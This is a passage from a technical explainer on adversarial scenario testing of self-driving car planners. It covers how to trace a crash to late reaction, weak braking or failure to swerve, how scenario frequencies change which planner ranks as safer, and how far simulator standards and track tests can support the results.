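The harder cut-ins also suggest that following other cars too closely is probably not the only reason Flow Planner fails more than Diffusion Planner. In a cut-in, the adversary controls how much room it leaves, so the planner's usual following distance matters less. Flow Planner still failed 58% of these scenarios, compared with 15% for Diffusion Planner. Close following could still contribute if Flow Planner opens up less of a gap before the adversary brakes.

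### Finding the cause of a crash

A planner that crashes after a cut-in may have noticed the threat too late, braked too gently or failed to steer around the other car. A recording of the run usually shows which, if the tester compares it with the planner's run through the original scene. The useful measurements are:

- when the attack became visible
- when the planner's plan first differed from its plan in the original scene
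- when the car actually began to slow down, and how hard it braked
- how far it moved sideways, and whether the next lane was free
- the speed at impact

A long delay between the attack and the first changed plan suggests that the planner recognized the attack late. For a planner that receives exact object positions, this means it predicted the other car's movement badly. If the plan changed promptly but the car slowed down late, the controller is the more likely cause.

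The tester can confirm the cause by replaying the crash and changing only one part of the planner's response. In the example below, planners X and Y face a car that cuts in 15 m ahead with a closing speed of 8 m/s. Planner Z faces a slow car that pulls out 30 m ahead with a closing speed of 20 m/s. The table shows how much room each response needs.

| Planner's own response | Room needed | Same braking, but starting at 0.5 s | Same start, but braking at 8 m/s² |
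|---|---|---|---|
| X brakes after 1.5 s at 5 m/s² | 18.4 m, crash | 10.4 m, no crash | 16 m, crash |
| Y brakes after 0.5 s at 2 m/s² | 20 m, crash | No change | 8 m, no crash |
| Z brakes after 0.5 s at 8 m/s² | 35 m, crash | No change | No change |

X reacted too late, and Y braked too gently. Z could not have prevented its crash by braking better, so it should have swerved if the next lane was free. Some crashes have no single cause. For example, if X had started braking after 1.2 seconds, it would have needed 16 m, and either reacting sooner or braking harder would have prevented the crash. The tester should count such cases separately instead of attributing them to the first explanation they tried.

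Researchers can also change one part of the software and rerun the whole test. Hu and colleagues kept their optimised plans but removed the layer that carries them out. That layer limits the speed when a radar detects something ahead and applies the brakes more smoothly. Without it, the car completed the same number of routes, but collisions rose from 10 to 16. A considerable share of that system's safety came from how the car carried out the plans, so it would have been wrong to credit the result to the planner alone.

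In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to diagnose the failures of five planners on more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes. According to the diagnosis, an imitation-learned planner often responded late or not at all when the car ahead braked, while a planner that follows the lane graph made abrupt, unstable swerves. The researchers describe the attribution of causes as still relatively coarse. Such a diagnosis is a good way to choose which factor to change, but it remains a hypothesis until changing that factor makes the failures go away.

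### From chosen attacks to the road

A failure rate of 12% on adversarial scenarios does not mean that a planner crashes in 12% of dangerous situations on the road, let alone on 12% of trips. The tester chose the attacks, and some of them may almost never happen. The expected number of crashes per kilometre is

$$\text{crash rate} = \sum_i f_i\, p_i$$

where *f_i* is how often a situation of type *i* occurs per kilometre and *p_i* is the probability that the planner crashes in it. An adversarial test estimates only the *p_i*.

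Which planner is safer can depend on the *f_i*, the frequencies of the scenario types. Suppose planner A fails 10% of cut-ins and 30% of scenarios in which the car ahead brakes, while planner B fails 20% and 10%. The script library in *To Route or to Adapt?* has 42 cut-ins and only 4 braking cases, so pooling them would mostly measure performance on cut-ins and would favor A. In the US crash statistics that Zeng and colleagues cite, a vehicle changing lanes accounts for 5.7% of crashes and a braking vehicle ahead for 7.2%. Weighting the two failure rates by those shares would favor B.

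| Weights | Cut-ins for each braking case | A fails | B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of scripts | 10.5 | 11.7% | 19.1% |
| US crash statistics | 0.8 | 21.2% | 14.4% |

The planners' ranking reverses even though neither drives any differently. A is safer if cut-ins are more than twice as common as braking cases, and B is safer below that ratio. When the true frequencies are unknown, reporting this break-even ratio lets readers judge which planner would be safer on their own roads.

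Crash statistics are an imperfect source of weights because they count only situations in which people crashed. A situation may be common in them because it happens often or because human drivers handle it badly. The weights should reflect how often a situation arises, whether or not it ends in a crash. Peng, Guo and colleagues matched the crash types in their set to US statistics, though about 9% of the scenarios would have to change type for the broad categories to match exactly. Lane changes are still too common because the recorded scenes they started from contain many cars in neighbouring lanes.

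The same applies to severity within one scenario type. If 95% of braking cases on the road resembled the default nuScenes scenarios of Zeng and colleagues and 5% resembled the harder ones, Flow Planner would fail in about 14% of cases and Diffusion Planner in 8%. The gap would be about 6 points, compared with 31 in the harder test. Most braking on real roads is gentler than in either set of scenarios.

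How often dangerous situations arise can also depend on the planner. Other cars cut in more often in front of a planner that leaves long gaps, and a planner that brakes abruptly is more likely to be hit from behind. A fixed test compares planners' responses fairly because it gives each one the same number of adversarial scenarios, but it can't measure how often each planner would encounter such situations on the road.

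Only driving on real roads provides those frequencies directly. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains why even real-world crash counts are not enough on their own: a company that drives more will have more crashes. It cites a study that compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers. Dividing by distance accounts for how much the cars drove, but the comparison still depends on how the researchers built the benchmark, where the cars drove and under what conditions.

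### Whether the simulator is good enough

All the crash probabilities discussed here also depend on the simulator. Suppose the simulated brakes respond instantly, while a real car's brakes take 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, the real car gets 2.4 m closer before it starts to slow down. A planner that stopped with 5 m to spare in the simulator would still avoid the crash, but one that stopped with 1 m to spare would not. The same simulator error can therefore change how two planners rank, and it is most likely to hurt a planner that brakes late and hard.

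In November 2026, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506, the first international standard for judging whether a simulator is trustworthy enough for testing automated vehicles. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it covers the simulator's performance, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. The standard supports, but does not replace, two new sets of global rules, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which require manufacturers to combine evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and to show that each test environment is credible.

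Using a qualified simulator to compare planners would make the measured crash probabilities more believable, but it would not make the attacks more typical of real traffic or show how often they occur there. The part of the standard on use matters here because a simulator that is accurate enough for gentle braking on a highway may not be accurate enough for a swerve at the limit of the tyres' grip.

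Track tests can check individual scenarios. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) staged two situations resembling its generated scenarios on a closed road and ran a real automated vehicle through each 15 times. The vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian stepping out from a hidden position in 11 runs, and failed to change course for an accelerating scooter during a left turn in 9, even though the researchers had limited its speed.

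The paper calls this definitive evidence that its scenarios find physical risks and not just simulation artefacts. The tests show that such situations can make a real vehicle fail. But the paper's account of the tests gives no simulated failure rate for the same vehicle in the same two situations, so the tests can't show how accurate the simulator's rates are. A stronger check would run two planners in the same car through several scenarios, on the track and in simulation, and compare when they start to brake, how hard they brake and which one fails more often.
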